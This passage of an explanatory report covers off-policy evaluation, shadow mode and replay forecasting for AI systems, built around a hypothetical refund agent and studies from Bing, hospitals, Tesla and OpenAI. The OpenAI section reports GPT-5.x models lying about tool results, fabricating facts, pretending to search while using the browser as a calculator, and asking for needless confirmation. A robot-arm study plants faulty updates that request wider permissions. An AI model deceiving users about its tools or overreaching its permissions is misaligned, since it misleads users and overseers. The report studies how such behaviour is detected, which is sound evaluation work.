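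A little randomness would make the estimate much more precise. Suppose the shop had paid a random 5% of the claims without photographs, or about 100 of them, and 80% turned out to be genuine. Each of these claims would get a weight of 20. The plain estimate would be close to 89.6%, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, instead of a range 20 points wide. With a €40 limit on payments, the 20 or so false claims would cost at most about €800. The shop would have to decide to do this before it handled the claims.

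The shop can use the same randomised log to evaluate many later candidate policies, such as one that pays claims without photographs only if they come from long-standing customers, or one that pays them only below €15. The fewer logged payments match a candidate, the less precise its estimate will be.

### Testing the method on live advertising

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes a classic application of these methods to advertising on Microsoft's search engine Bing. An ad had to reach a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear above the search results instead of beside them. The researchers wanted to know what would happen if they raised or lowered the reserves.

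They multiplied the reserves for each results page by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 95% of the time. Over five weeks they collected 22 million pages. To estimate the effect of a different reserve, they weighted each page by the probability of its random number under the new setting, divided by its probability under the setting they had used.

They also ran a second group of the same size with reserves cut by about 18%. The number of prominent ads, the clicks and the revenue per page in this live group closely matched the estimates. The randomness caused a small but statistically significant rise in the number of prominent ads compared with an unrandomised group, and no significant change in clicks or revenue.

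This is good evidence that reweighting works when its assumptions hold. It is weaker evidence about forecasting, because the live group ran during the same five weeks as the logged one rather than afterwards. An 18% cut was also well within the range that the random numbers had explored. The researchers assigned each page separately, regardless of who was searching, so the comparison left out any gradual change in how users or advertisers behaved. They call this an isolation assumption and advise measuring other quantities, such as how relevant human judges find the ads, to check whether a change is harming users in ways the main estimate misses.

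The Bing study also gives a way to tell whether a poor estimate needs more data or different data. Bottou and colleagues discard cases whose weights exceed a chosen limit and then report two intervals. The outer interval reflects the sample size, so it shrinks as more data comes in. The inner interval shows how much the answer depends on situations that the log barely covers. In the photograph example, it runs from 73.6% to 93.6%. A wide inner interval means the shop should change how it randomises. Bottou and colleagues warn against the self-normalised estimator when the log leaves such gaps, and the 92% above shows why.

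If the shop refuses requests above a certain fraud score, it could copy the Bing design by moving that threshold slightly up or down at random for each request. It could later estimate the effect of any nearby threshold.

### A lower bound that a candidate must pass

Before using a candidate at all, a cautious shop might require good evidence that at least 85% of its payments would go to genuine claims. With an estimate of 90% and a standard error of 0.019, the shop can be roughly 95% confident that the true figure is above 86.8%, so the candidate passes. With a standard error of 0.094, the lower bound drops to 74.5% and it fails. The candidate is equally good in both cases, but the second log contains too few of the decisions it would make to show this.

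This calculation assumes that chance errors follow a bell curve, which can be badly wrong if a few cases have enormous weights. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) derives a bound that doesn't need this assumption. The method caps each weighted outcome at a chosen value. Since capping can only lower the average, a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. The method uses a twentieth of the data to choose the cap and the rest to calculate the bound.

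They tested their method on a standard toy problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, using 100,000 runs of up to 20 steps. Scores lie between 0 and 1, but a single weighted score could in principle reach about 2.5 billion. The largest weighted score they saw was 316, and the average was 0.191. A common textbook inequality gave a 95% lower bound of about minus 5.8 million, which is useless because scores can't be negative, while their own inequality gave 0.154.

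For a more realistic test, they built a simulator from the records of a large company's website, where a policy chose which kind of advertisement to show. The old policy got about 0.077 clicks per visitor over 20 advertisements and the new one got 0.086. Two million simulated visitors were enough to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. A site with several hundred thousand visitors a day might get that many in a week or two, but the shop would need more than five months to receive two million refund requests. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that bounds of this kind can require too much data for fields such as robotics.

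The same three researchers turned the bound into a complete procedure in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). The user sets a minimum performance and an acceptable risk of approving a policy that falls below it. The algorithm uses a fifth of the data to choose one candidate and tests that candidate once on the rest. If the candidate fails, the algorithm proposes nothing. It tests only one candidate because testing more on the same data would raise the chance that a bad one passes by luck.

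Repeating the procedure also adds risk. After k rounds at a risk of δ each, the chance of approving at least one bad policy can be as high as kδ, according to Thomas (2017), who corrected the original figure in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. For a shop that accepts a 5% risk every month, the chance over a year could be as high as 60%. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses similar bounds to deploy new models automatically.

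All these guarantees hold only if future cases resemble past ones. If a candidate policy passes on requests from the spring, the guarantee doesn't extend to the Christmas rush, when requests may be different.

### Long sequences and language-model agents

The refund agent takes several actions on each request, and each choice can affect the next. The log then has to be reweighted for the whole sequence, by multiplying together the ratios for all T steps:

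$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here hₜ is everything that happened before step t. Suppose the candidate's choice at each step is fixed, and the old policy had a 50% chance of making the same choice. After ten steps, one logged sequence in 1,024 matches the candidate, and it gets a weight of 1,024. A log of 10,000 requests would contain about ten matches. After 20 steps, about one in a million matches, and the log would probably contain none.

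Language models make this much worse because each token, or word fragment, they produce is a separate choice. If a candidate makes every token in a 200-token message 5% more likely than the old model did, the message's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Companies that sell access to a model also often don't disclose these probabilities.

A language model's natural randomness doesn't solve the problem, because the model may word its message differently each time and still refuse the same claim on every attempt. The log would then show no variation in the decisions the shop cares about, only in the wording.

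In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used the standard methods to rank agents from logs that other agents had produced. The logs covered four sets of text-based tasks, including shopping on a simulated website, and the weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The researchers then ran the agents and compared each method's ranking with the actual results, using a rank correlation that is +1 for the correct order and −1 for the reverse. Averaged over six comparisons, the plain weighted estimate scored −0.61 and the doubly robust one −0.15. The self-normalised estimate scored +0.48, but this was partly an accident of rounding, because some weights were too small for the computer to store.

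Liu and colleagues instead train a simulator on the logs. The candidate takes an action, the simulator generates the environment's response, and the two alternate until the task ends. This scored +0.82 on average and was the only method with a positive score in all six comparisons. But five of the comparisons covered only five policies, and most were the same agent with more and more random actions mixed in. Ranking those is probably easier than ranking two competently built agents. The score also reflects only the order, so it doesn't show whether the simulator could predict that an agent would get 4% of the shop's refunds wrong rather than 8%. A simulator trained on old logs must also extrapolate to actions that those logs lack.

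Another remedy is to match replies by meaning instead of exact wording. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It gives more weight to logged replies that resemble the new model's, and uses those to correct the scores given by a panel of small language models. In one test, it used human votes on other models' answers to estimate how often people would prefer GPT-4's. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between pairs of model answers.

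The plain weighted estimate of GPT-4's win rate was off by 41 percentage points on average, the doubly robust estimate by 8.8 and the new method by 4.9. The weights for the first two were estimated because the true probabilities were unavailable. A method that corrected the graders without any reweighting was off by 8.6 points, so the doubly robust estimator's weights didn't help in this test. Even an error of 4.9 points could reverse the order of two closely matched models.

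Matching by meaning could be risky for refunds. Liu and colleagues point out that two texts that differ only in a negation may get similar numbers but lead to very different results. "We will refund you" and "we will not refund you" are an example. Xiang and colleagues evaluate only single replies and leave longer exchanges to future work.

The logs are also confounded if users chose which model to use. A person who likes short answers may pick a terse model and then rate it highly. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that a small experiment that assigns models at random can solve this when combined with fresh replies to stored prompts. The experiment measures how people rate different kinds of reply to a given prompt, which makes it possible to score the fresh replies. The logs aren't needed to make the comparison valid, but they can make it more precise. The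 paper compares six ways of using them, and none was best in every case. The result covers only single replies from models included in the experiment, so it would not apply to an agent that takes several messages to settle a refund.

The shop may be able to avoid most of the difficulty by ignoring the agent's intermediate steps. Bottou and colleagues obtained estimates for a much wider range of reserves when they weighted pages by the ads users saw instead of the hidden scores behind them, since users can't react to scores they never see. Similarly, if customers respond only to whether they are paid, the shop can treat the billions of possible texts as two actions, paying or refusing, and needs only the probability that each policy pays a given request. It could estimate this probability for the agent by running the agent several times on the stored request with its tools disconnected. The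 old policy would still need some randomness in its decisions. The shortcut fails if the wording of a refusal affects whether the customer comes back, which seems quite likely.

### Judging a medical AI by what it changes

*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers of medical AI should estimate a model's causal effect on patients' health from the start, because a model in a hospital is useful only if it changes what clinicians do and those changes improve patients' health. Medical researchers usually assess a model by how accurately it predicts diagnoses or outcomes in past records, which the paper argues is the wrong target.

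They give the example of a model that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm the disease with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs about 20 times as much. The records therefore show who has the disease only among patients whom a doctor sent for a scan. If the hospital uses the model only on those patients, it may avoid some unnecessary scans, but it won't find the people whose disease doctors are missing. If the hospital uses it on everyone with an electrocardiogram, the disease will be less common than in the test data, so a larger share of the model's alarms may be false.

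Joshi and colleagues recommend doing both a silent trial, the medical form of shadow mode, and off-policy evaluation before an expensive randomised trial. Off-policy evaluation here estimates what would happen if clinicians acted on the model's advice. They report that few developers of medical AI know or use it, and that many people in the field do not accept it. They want it to be more widely used and accepted, but insist that developers check how much the results depend on assumptions that may be false.

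Their argument about the target is convincing, and it would apply equally to the shop, which wants fewer bad refunds and not just accurate predictions of fraud. But off-policy evaluation is harder in medicine than it was at Bing. Doctors don't choose treatments at random or write down the probability of each choice, and they often act on things that aren't recorded, such as how ill a patient looks. Researchers therefore have to estimate the weights, and a hidden confounder can bias the result. So off-policy evaluation seems better suited to choosing which models deserve a trial than to replacing the trial.

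## What does running a system in shadow mode reveal, and what does it miss?

In shadow mode, the agent decides live requests but nobody acts on its answers. The shop learns whether the agent receives the right data, finishes in time and would decide differently from staff, but not what those different decisions would have led to. Off-policy evaluation works well only if the old policy decided partly at random, but shadow mode doesn't require this.

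### From a live request to a comparison

When a refund request arrives, the shop's software gives the agent a copy of everything a staff member could see at that moment. The agent picks an action, which the software records but does not carry out. Staff decide the request as usual, without seeing the agent's choice, and the software records their decision next to it. Weeks later, the software adds what happened afterward, such as a bank dispute or another order. The shop can then compare the agent's choice with the staff's decision on each request.

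The software has to copy each case file before staff start work on it. A later copy might include a staff note that the photograph looks edited, and the agent would get credit for someone else's suspicion. Staff mustn't see the agent's answers either, because they might start to follow them, which would inflate the agreement between the two sets of decisions. The safest way to stop the agent from acting on real cases is to give it a login without permission to pay refunds or send emails.

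Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software that automates these steps for hospital pathology departments. It checks the laboratory's records for new tissue slides at set intervals. Each search overlaps with the previous one, and an identifier built from the slide, the model and its version prevents duplicate runs. The software submits one job per slide, logs any failure and later attaches outside information to the right result. Three institutions have used it to run EAGLE, a model that predicts from an ordinary stained slide whether a tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. Campanella and colleagues give no accuracy figures, so their evidence shows only that the software can work in three hospitals with different computer systems.

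Their design shows how much can go wrong before a model's accuracy matters. The system may overlook an eligible patient, a slide may be missing, or a result may arrive too late to use. The shop should count such failures too. If the agent answers only 11,400 of 12,000 requests in time, its accuracy on those 11,400 probably overstates its accuracy on all 12,000, because the other 600 are likely to include many of the hardest.

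A shadow-mode result also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow deployment for high-risk uses of language models, but notes that suppliers release new models, organisations change their prompts, and the documents a model draws on change. If a shop rewrites the agent's instructions after a good month in shadow mode, it would be deploying a different system from the one it tested.

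### What a disagreement rate can settle

Suppose the agent and the staff disagree on 960 of a day's 12,000 requests, or 8%. On the other 11,040, the customer would have received the same decision from either. If outcomes depend only on the decision, those customers would also have behaved the same way, so any difference in outcomes between the two policies must come from the 960.

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the customer orders again within three months, each disagreement can change the total by at most one. The two policies' averages can therefore differ by at most 960/12,000, or 8 percentage points:

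$$\left|V_{\text{agent}} - V_{\text{staff}}\right| = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[Y_i(b_i) - Y_i(a_i)\big]\right| \le d$$

Here Yᵢ(a) is the outcome, 0 or 1, that request i would have under action a. The staff's action is aᵢ, the agent's is bᵢ, and d is the share of requests on which these actions differ. When the actions match, the term in square brackets is zero.

If 60% of customers order again under the staff's decisions, the rate under the agent's decisions must be between 52% and 68%. The largest possible gain is eight points, so a shop that needs ten to justify the cost of the agent can end the evaluation without waiting three months for outcomes.

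If the gap could still matter, the shop should concentrate its checking on the disagreements. Suppose the only choices are to pay or refuse, so exactly one side is right in each disagreement. Experienced reviewers investigate a random 300 of the 960 and side with the agent in 180, or 60%. The agent's error rate is then lower than the staff's by 8% × (0.6 − 0.4), or 1.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.45 points. If the reviewers had instead picked 300 requests from the whole day, only about 24 would have been disagreements, and the standard error would have been 1.6 points, as large as the difference. They would have needed to check about 3,900 requests to match the precision they got from the 300 disagreements.

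The shop also doesn't need to run the agent on every request, which would take as much computing as using it for real. Running it on a random tenth of requests would produce about 96 disagreements a day, so the shop would have 300 to review in a little over three days.

Some of the decisions on which staff and the agent agree still need checking, because both may pay anyone who sends a convincing fake photograph, and comparing their decisions would not reveal the mistake. Having a second staff member decide a sample of requests without seeing the first decision would also help, because it would show how often staff disagree with each other. If two staff members disagree on 7% of requests, it is not unusual for an agent to disagree with staff on 8%.

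The 8-point limit applies to the average across all customers, and the difference within a single group can be larger. If all 960 disagreements involved the 1,200 customers who write in a foreign language, outcomes in that group could differ by up to 80 points. For amounts of money, the limit is the disagreement rate times the largest possible difference on one request. With a €40 cap, the limit is €3.20 a request on average, or €38,400 a day.

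The limit also fails if customers react to the wording of a decision, or if the agent's reputation changes which requests arrive.

Some failures, such as a proposal to refund €40,000 for a mug, are obvious from the recorded answer without waiting for an outcome. If the agent makes no such proposal in n requests, the shop can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. After one day of 12,000 requests without such a proposal, this upper limit is 1 in 4,000, which still allows three a day at full exposure. After a month of 360,000 requests without one, the limit falls to one every ten days.

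### What silent trials have found in hospitals

A kidney disease model at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children did well on stored images, then failed completely in shadow mode. *The silent trial* describes the model, which was meant to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage that would need surgery. The original data covered 1,643 kidneys from 294 patients, and the model's AUC on a random fifth of that data was 0.90. AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen case with the condition higher than a randomly chosen case without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

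From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients' images while clinicians treated those patients as usual, without seeing the predictions. The model's AUC was 0.50 on the 523 kidneys imaged. It flagged every kidney as blocked, so it was right about the 136 that were blocked and wrong about the other 387.

The team suspected that the patients had changed. They were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side. But when the team gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney, the AUC rose only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and read them back in, the AUC rose to 0.85.

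The team then retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys from 202 patients. The AUC was 0.91, or 0.92 for a version that used only the images. This trial is better evidence that the repair worked than the first trial, which the team had used to find the repair. The two versions caught 97% and 99% of the blocked kidneys but wrongly flagged nearly half of the others. The model would spare infants unpleasant tests only if surgeons trusted its negative results, and a silent trial can't test whether they would.

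The study counted a case as "blocked" if surgeons eventually operated, so it measured how well the model predicted their decisions. The predictions had to be hidden from the surgeons, because if the flags had led them to operate more often, the model would have appeared more accurate.

The Toronto case is a strong argument for testing a model where it will be used, since file formats can easily differ between hospitals. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) identifies a lack of such local evidence as a major gap in medical AI. Melissa McCradden, who also worked on the Toronto study, told Adelaide University that she would like silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

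Greater Manchester's hospitals had already chosen a system that can detect 124 abnormalities on a chest X-ray, and they used shadow mode to decide which abnormalities should move a patient up the queue for a radiologist. For *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), Bramley, Sharman and colleagues ran the system silently in seven hospital trusts in June and July 2024, on 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors. They also ran it on older X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer, and compared three lists of abnormalities.

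| Abnormalities that trigger priority | Known cancers flagged | Shadow-mode X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 with the strongest link to cancer | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 chosen by clinicians | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| All 41 in the "high" group | 97.3% | 37.9% |

Shadow mode supplied the last column, which is useful and fairly reliable. A hospital that chose all 41 abnormalities would have to prioritise more than a third of its X-rays. The cancer column comes from old records. Nobody followed up the 13,802 patients, and Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1% of them had a detectable cancer. On that assumption, they estimate that if the hospital used the clinicians' list, 99.95% of the patients left in the ordinary queue would have no detectable cancer. This is less impressive than it seems, because the figure would be 99% if everybody were left in the ordinary queue.

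The original report had described an abnormality for every known cancer, so the study can't show whether the system finds cancers that radiologists miss. The clinicians also chose their 32 abnormalities after looking at the same two groups of patients, which may make the results look slightly better than they would on new patients. Two authors worked for the companies that supplied the AI and its platform. The study did not test whether priority leads to an earlier diagnosis.

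Silent trials are becoming common in medicine, but there are no formal guidelines for running them. A 2026 review by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues found that they vary widely. Tikhomirov told Adelaide University that some focused on measures with no clinical use, while others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. Campanella and colleagues say the review counted 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries, and they believe that only their own EAGLE trial tested a model on ordinary stained tissue slides.

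*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies of medical AI after development. It puts silent trials in a separate category from monitoring of live systems so that readers don't mistake one for the other. This seems sensible, given how little direct evidence from live use the review found.

### What engineers use it for

Engineers often use shadow mode to discard bad ideas early. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 engineers who maintained machine-learning systems in fields such as banking, advertising and autonomous vehicles. One ran new models alongside the current one to see how much difference an extra input would make. Another used shadow results to persuade product managers that a change was worth releasing. A third, at a company where a full staged release could take several months,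 used shadow results to reject ideas that would have failed later.

The engineers interviewed did not regard shadow mode as enough by itself. One said that early stages give too poor a sample of how a model will behave in production. Shankar and colleagues add that shadow mode can't evaluate products with a feedback loop, such as recommender systems, because users never interact with the hidden recommendations. Engineers therefore can't learn whether people like the recommendations, but they could still discover that the new system crashes or recommends products that are out of stock. The interviews show what engineers do and believe, but they don't measure how many faults shadow mode catches.

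Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Governed Capability Evolution*, using a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. They created updates to the arm's skills and planted faults in some, such as excessive retries or requests for wider permissions. Each update that passed initial checks ran in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and then in shadow mode, where it received the same inputs as the version in use but did not control the arm.

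Sandbox testing found 60% of the problems detected at these two stages, and shadow mode found the other 40%. Unstable retrying appeared only in shadow mode, about eight times in each run of the experiment. Qin and colleagues attribute this to shadow mode's more realistic timing.

The 40% figure is a poor guide to other systems. Qin and colleagues simulated the faults, the sandbox and the "live" operation, so the figure depends on how different they made the sandbox from the "live" operation. When they recalculated their results without the shadow stage, the share of faulty updates that went into use rose from zero to 8.3%, so other checks would evidently have stopped most of what shadow mode caught.

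When every update went straight into use, the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the final round, but it stayed at zero with all the checks. The arm completed 67.4% of its tasks with the checks and 72.9% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant in 15 runs.

The experiment also tested rollback. Once an update was in use, Qin and colleagues added sensor noise, delayed the arm's movements or changed where objects appeared, and the system tried to restore the previous version. It returned to a safe working state in about 80% of attempts, with little difference between the kinds of disturbance. Because rollback sometimes failed even in a simulator built to study it, operators have good reason to rehearse it before they need it.

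### Tesla's shadow mode

Tesla has described shadow mode as a way both to show that its software is safe and to improve it. In October 2016 it announced that all its new cars would have self-driving hardware. Chapman (2016) reported in *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* that the software would run in the background to gather data on when it might have avoided or caused accidents if it had been driving. The news site Teslarati reported that cars would log the moments when Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, would have acted, and compare them with what the driver did. The company would need large amounts of data to convince regulators.

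CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) reports that Elon Musk said at a company event in 2019 that the neural network watches and learns both when Autopilot is on and when it is off. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) treats Tesla's shadow mode mainly as a way to select data by picking out the unusual situations that are most useful for training.

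Shadow mode is much more useful for selecting data than for proving safety. If the software would have braked and the driver did not, engineers may want the recording no matter who was right. To claim that the software would have prevented an accident, they must also know what would have happened after it braked, including whether the car behind would have stopped in time. Accidents are also rare, so most disagreements end without one, and the fact that the driver's choice ended safely doesn't show that the software's choice would have been worse.

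No independently checked results from Tesla's shadow mode appear to be public, though outside researchers have tested the live system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a trial of Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature at the Mcity test track, where the car passed all ten sampled cases, including an aggressive driver and a jaywalker. This result is encouraging, but it is consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% on cases of that kind. It also can't confirm anything Tesla concluded from shadow mode, because the software was driving the car during the trial.

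### When nobody acts on the answer

Shadow mode leaves the shop with the selective-labels problem, because the outcome of a refused refund usually stays unknown. Suppose that among the 960 disagreements, staff paid 360 requests that the agent would have refused, and refused 600 that it would have paid. If 90 of the 360 paid requests turn out to be fraudulent, the agent was right about those 90 and wrong about the other 270. It could have been right about all, some or none of the 600 that staff refused. Its error rate could therefore be anything from 6.5 percentage points higher than the staff's to 3.5 points lower. That is narrower than the original range of 8 points either way, but it doesn't show which policy is better. Reviewers can investigate the 600 and give an opinion, which helps, but they can't observe what the customers would have done.

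Shadow mode also doesn't show how staff will react to the agent. Once its suggestions appear on screen, staff may approve them without reading them, or ignore them after a week of false alarms. El Arab and colleagues found signs of excessive trust in AI and extra workload among the failures in the studies they reviewed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* lists "impact on workflow" among the things shadow deployment can assess, which seems too generous. In shadow mode, operators can measure how long the model takes to answer, but not how long staff will spend reading and disputing its answers.

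Acting on a prediction can also change whether it comes true, which researchers call performative prediction. Suppose a hospital model in shadow mode warns that 100 patients are about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 40 of them do. If the model were live and doctors treated all 100 patients early, they might prevent 30 of those cases, so only ten warnings would prove correct. The model would appear much less accurate because doctors had successfully acted on its warnings.

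The effect can also make a bad prediction look good. If the shop's model predicts that a customer won't order again, and the shop refuses the refund for that reason, the refusal may drive the customer away. Accuracy in shadow mode therefore doesn't reliably predict accuracy in use, and it doesn't measure benefit. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) class this as a causal problem that checking for leaked data won't solve, in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*. To learn what acting on predictions does, researchers need a study with a suitable comparison of patients or actions.

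Yang and colleagues focus mainly on influence in the other direction, where doctors' actions help the model to predict. They cite an early sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems. Its AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers also excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The model seems to have relied heavily on evidence that doctors were already worried. An updated version's AUC fell much less under a similar restriction, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

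A silent trial can easily miss this weakness because doctors are still ordering the tests that give the model its clues. If the hospital then relied on the model for the first warning, those clues would come too late. Yang and colleagues recommend testing such a model only on predictions made before a recorded sign of suspicion, such as an order for a blood test. They warn that this also changes the mix of patients, so the fall in AUC doesn't measure exactly how much the model's performance depended on clues from doctors.

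### An agent's second step

Shadow mode also has difficulty testing an agent that takes several actions on each request, because the agent's actions don't affect what happens next. Suppose a customer reports a broken mug without sending a photograph. The agent would have asked for one, but staff refuse the refund, so no photograph arrives and the customer's next message is an angry reply to the refusal. If the software gives the agent this message, it is testing how well the agent handles someone else's decision. Qin and colleagues' robot arm has the same difficulty, since the version in use, not the candidate, determines every new position of the arm.

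The comparison between staff and agent is sound up to the first action on which they differ, because until then the agent is in a situation it would have reached by itself. Differences in lookups don't count, since lookups leave the customer's situation unchanged, but differences in messages, payments and refusals do.

A low disagreement rate per step can therefore be misleading. If the agent has an independent 8% chance of differing from staff at each step, it stays on the same path in only 66% of five-step requests (0.92⁵) and 43% of ten-step requests. Average yes-or-no outcomes could then differ by up to 34 and 57 percentage points, respectively, compared with 8 for a single step. For an agent, the shop should measure the share of requests in which the two paths separate at any point. Reviewers can judge the agent's action at the point of separation, but what it does afterwards on the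 staff's path is weak evidence.

To follow the agent further, the shop has to give it tools that respond without affecting anyone. Read-only tools can often stay connected, but even these may have side effects. Opening a message may mark it as read, and thousands of extra parcel queries a day may exceed the courier's limit.

For tools that change something, the shop can add a dry run, in which the tool makes all its usual checks and reports what it would have done without making the change. The payment system might confirm that the order exists, that €38 is within the limit and that the customer's card can receive a refund. This would catch many faulty requests. But the shop has to build a dry-run mode for each tool and update it whenever the real tool changes, and an outside supplier may not offer one.

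A dry run also doesn't update the records the agent reads. If the agent checks the order again after a simulated refund, the order still appears unrefunded, and a careful agent may try to issue the refund again. The log would then show a double refund that would not have happened in live use.

A stubbed tool, a stand-in that returns prepared answers, can avoid this if it keeps a private copy of the order. The agent's simulated payment changes the copy, and the next lookup shows the change. More realistic stubs take more work to build. A stub that tracks orders, payments, stock and messages is nearly a second version of the shop's systems, with its own bugs. If the stub never times out or rejects a valid card, an agent that handles such errors badly will pass the test.

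Neither method can supply the missing photograph. The shop would have to invent the customer's reply, perhaps with a simulated customer, or send the agent's question to a real customer. It could let the agent draft each message for staff to approve, so that the conversation follows the agent's choices. But that would no longer be shadow mode, because customers would receive the agent's words and staff would read its suggestions. Staff would also spend 40 hours a day on approvals if there were 600 requests a day, with two messages each and two minutes to check each message.

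## Can replaying past conversations forecast how a new model will behave?

Replay can forecast roughly how often a new language model will misbehave in ordinary conversations, according to results OpenAI published in June 2026. Replay is unlikely to reveal very rare failures. Most of the evidence also comes from the company that built the models.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

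1. **Sample.** The team picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** The candidate writes the next reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the live service.
3. **Audit.** An automated system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
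4. **Freeze and forecast.** The team adds anything new to its list and fixes the instructions for an AI grader that looks for each kind. If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. **Check.** After the release, the same grader counts the same behaviours in live conversations.

Unlike the reweighting estimators, replay doesn't require the old model's probabilities, because the candidate writes its own replies and the grader can score them directly. But it can only forecast faults that are visible in the reply or the reasoning behind it. The refund shop could forecast how often its agent would promise money it has no power to pay, but not how many customers would order again.

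Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four successive releases of the models behind ChatGPT: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They left out business customers, conversations with attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The team forecast 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

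The team publicly registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release in March. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the published forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before release. It reconstructed the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

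The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. They covered nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13, while the difficult prompts did so in seven.

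Three of the six misses from the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. Every model had a perfect score on that content, so the test could not predict any change. The simulation's lead was smaller over all 27 cases, at 20 to 16.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
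|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, which means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast suggested that this habit had almost disappeared, but it had become three times as common, and the live rate was 21 times the forecast.

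Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures the probability each forecast gave to the observed count, so a few large errors on common behaviours can determine the average. The simulation's gain on lying about tools roughly offset its loss on fabricated facts, and a further loss on calculator hacking left its average worse.

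Williams and colleagues emphasise the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation came closer than a forecast of "no change" on eight of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change that much, and choosing them afterwards guarantees that the "no change" forecast was badly wrong. On the other nine behaviours, the simulation came closer on only three. Still, the simulation predicted that lies about tools would triple, and a forecast of no change can never give a developer that kind of warning. The simulation therefore seems useful as an alarm, even though its average score was no better.

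*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the research, reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all forecasts. The forecast and live rates were also strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But much of that correlation probably arises because some behaviours are always common and others always rare, which a forecast of no change would also capture.

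The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success. The team later ran it on a simulation of the GPT-5.1 release, and it detected calculator hacking, which had first appeared in that model. This is encouraging, but the fault was fairly common and the team already knew about it. An audit of GPT-5.4's live conversations found nothing new. If the audit detects everything that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, this result rules out new faults more common than about 3 in 100,000.

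### Was the set-up wrong, or the conversations?

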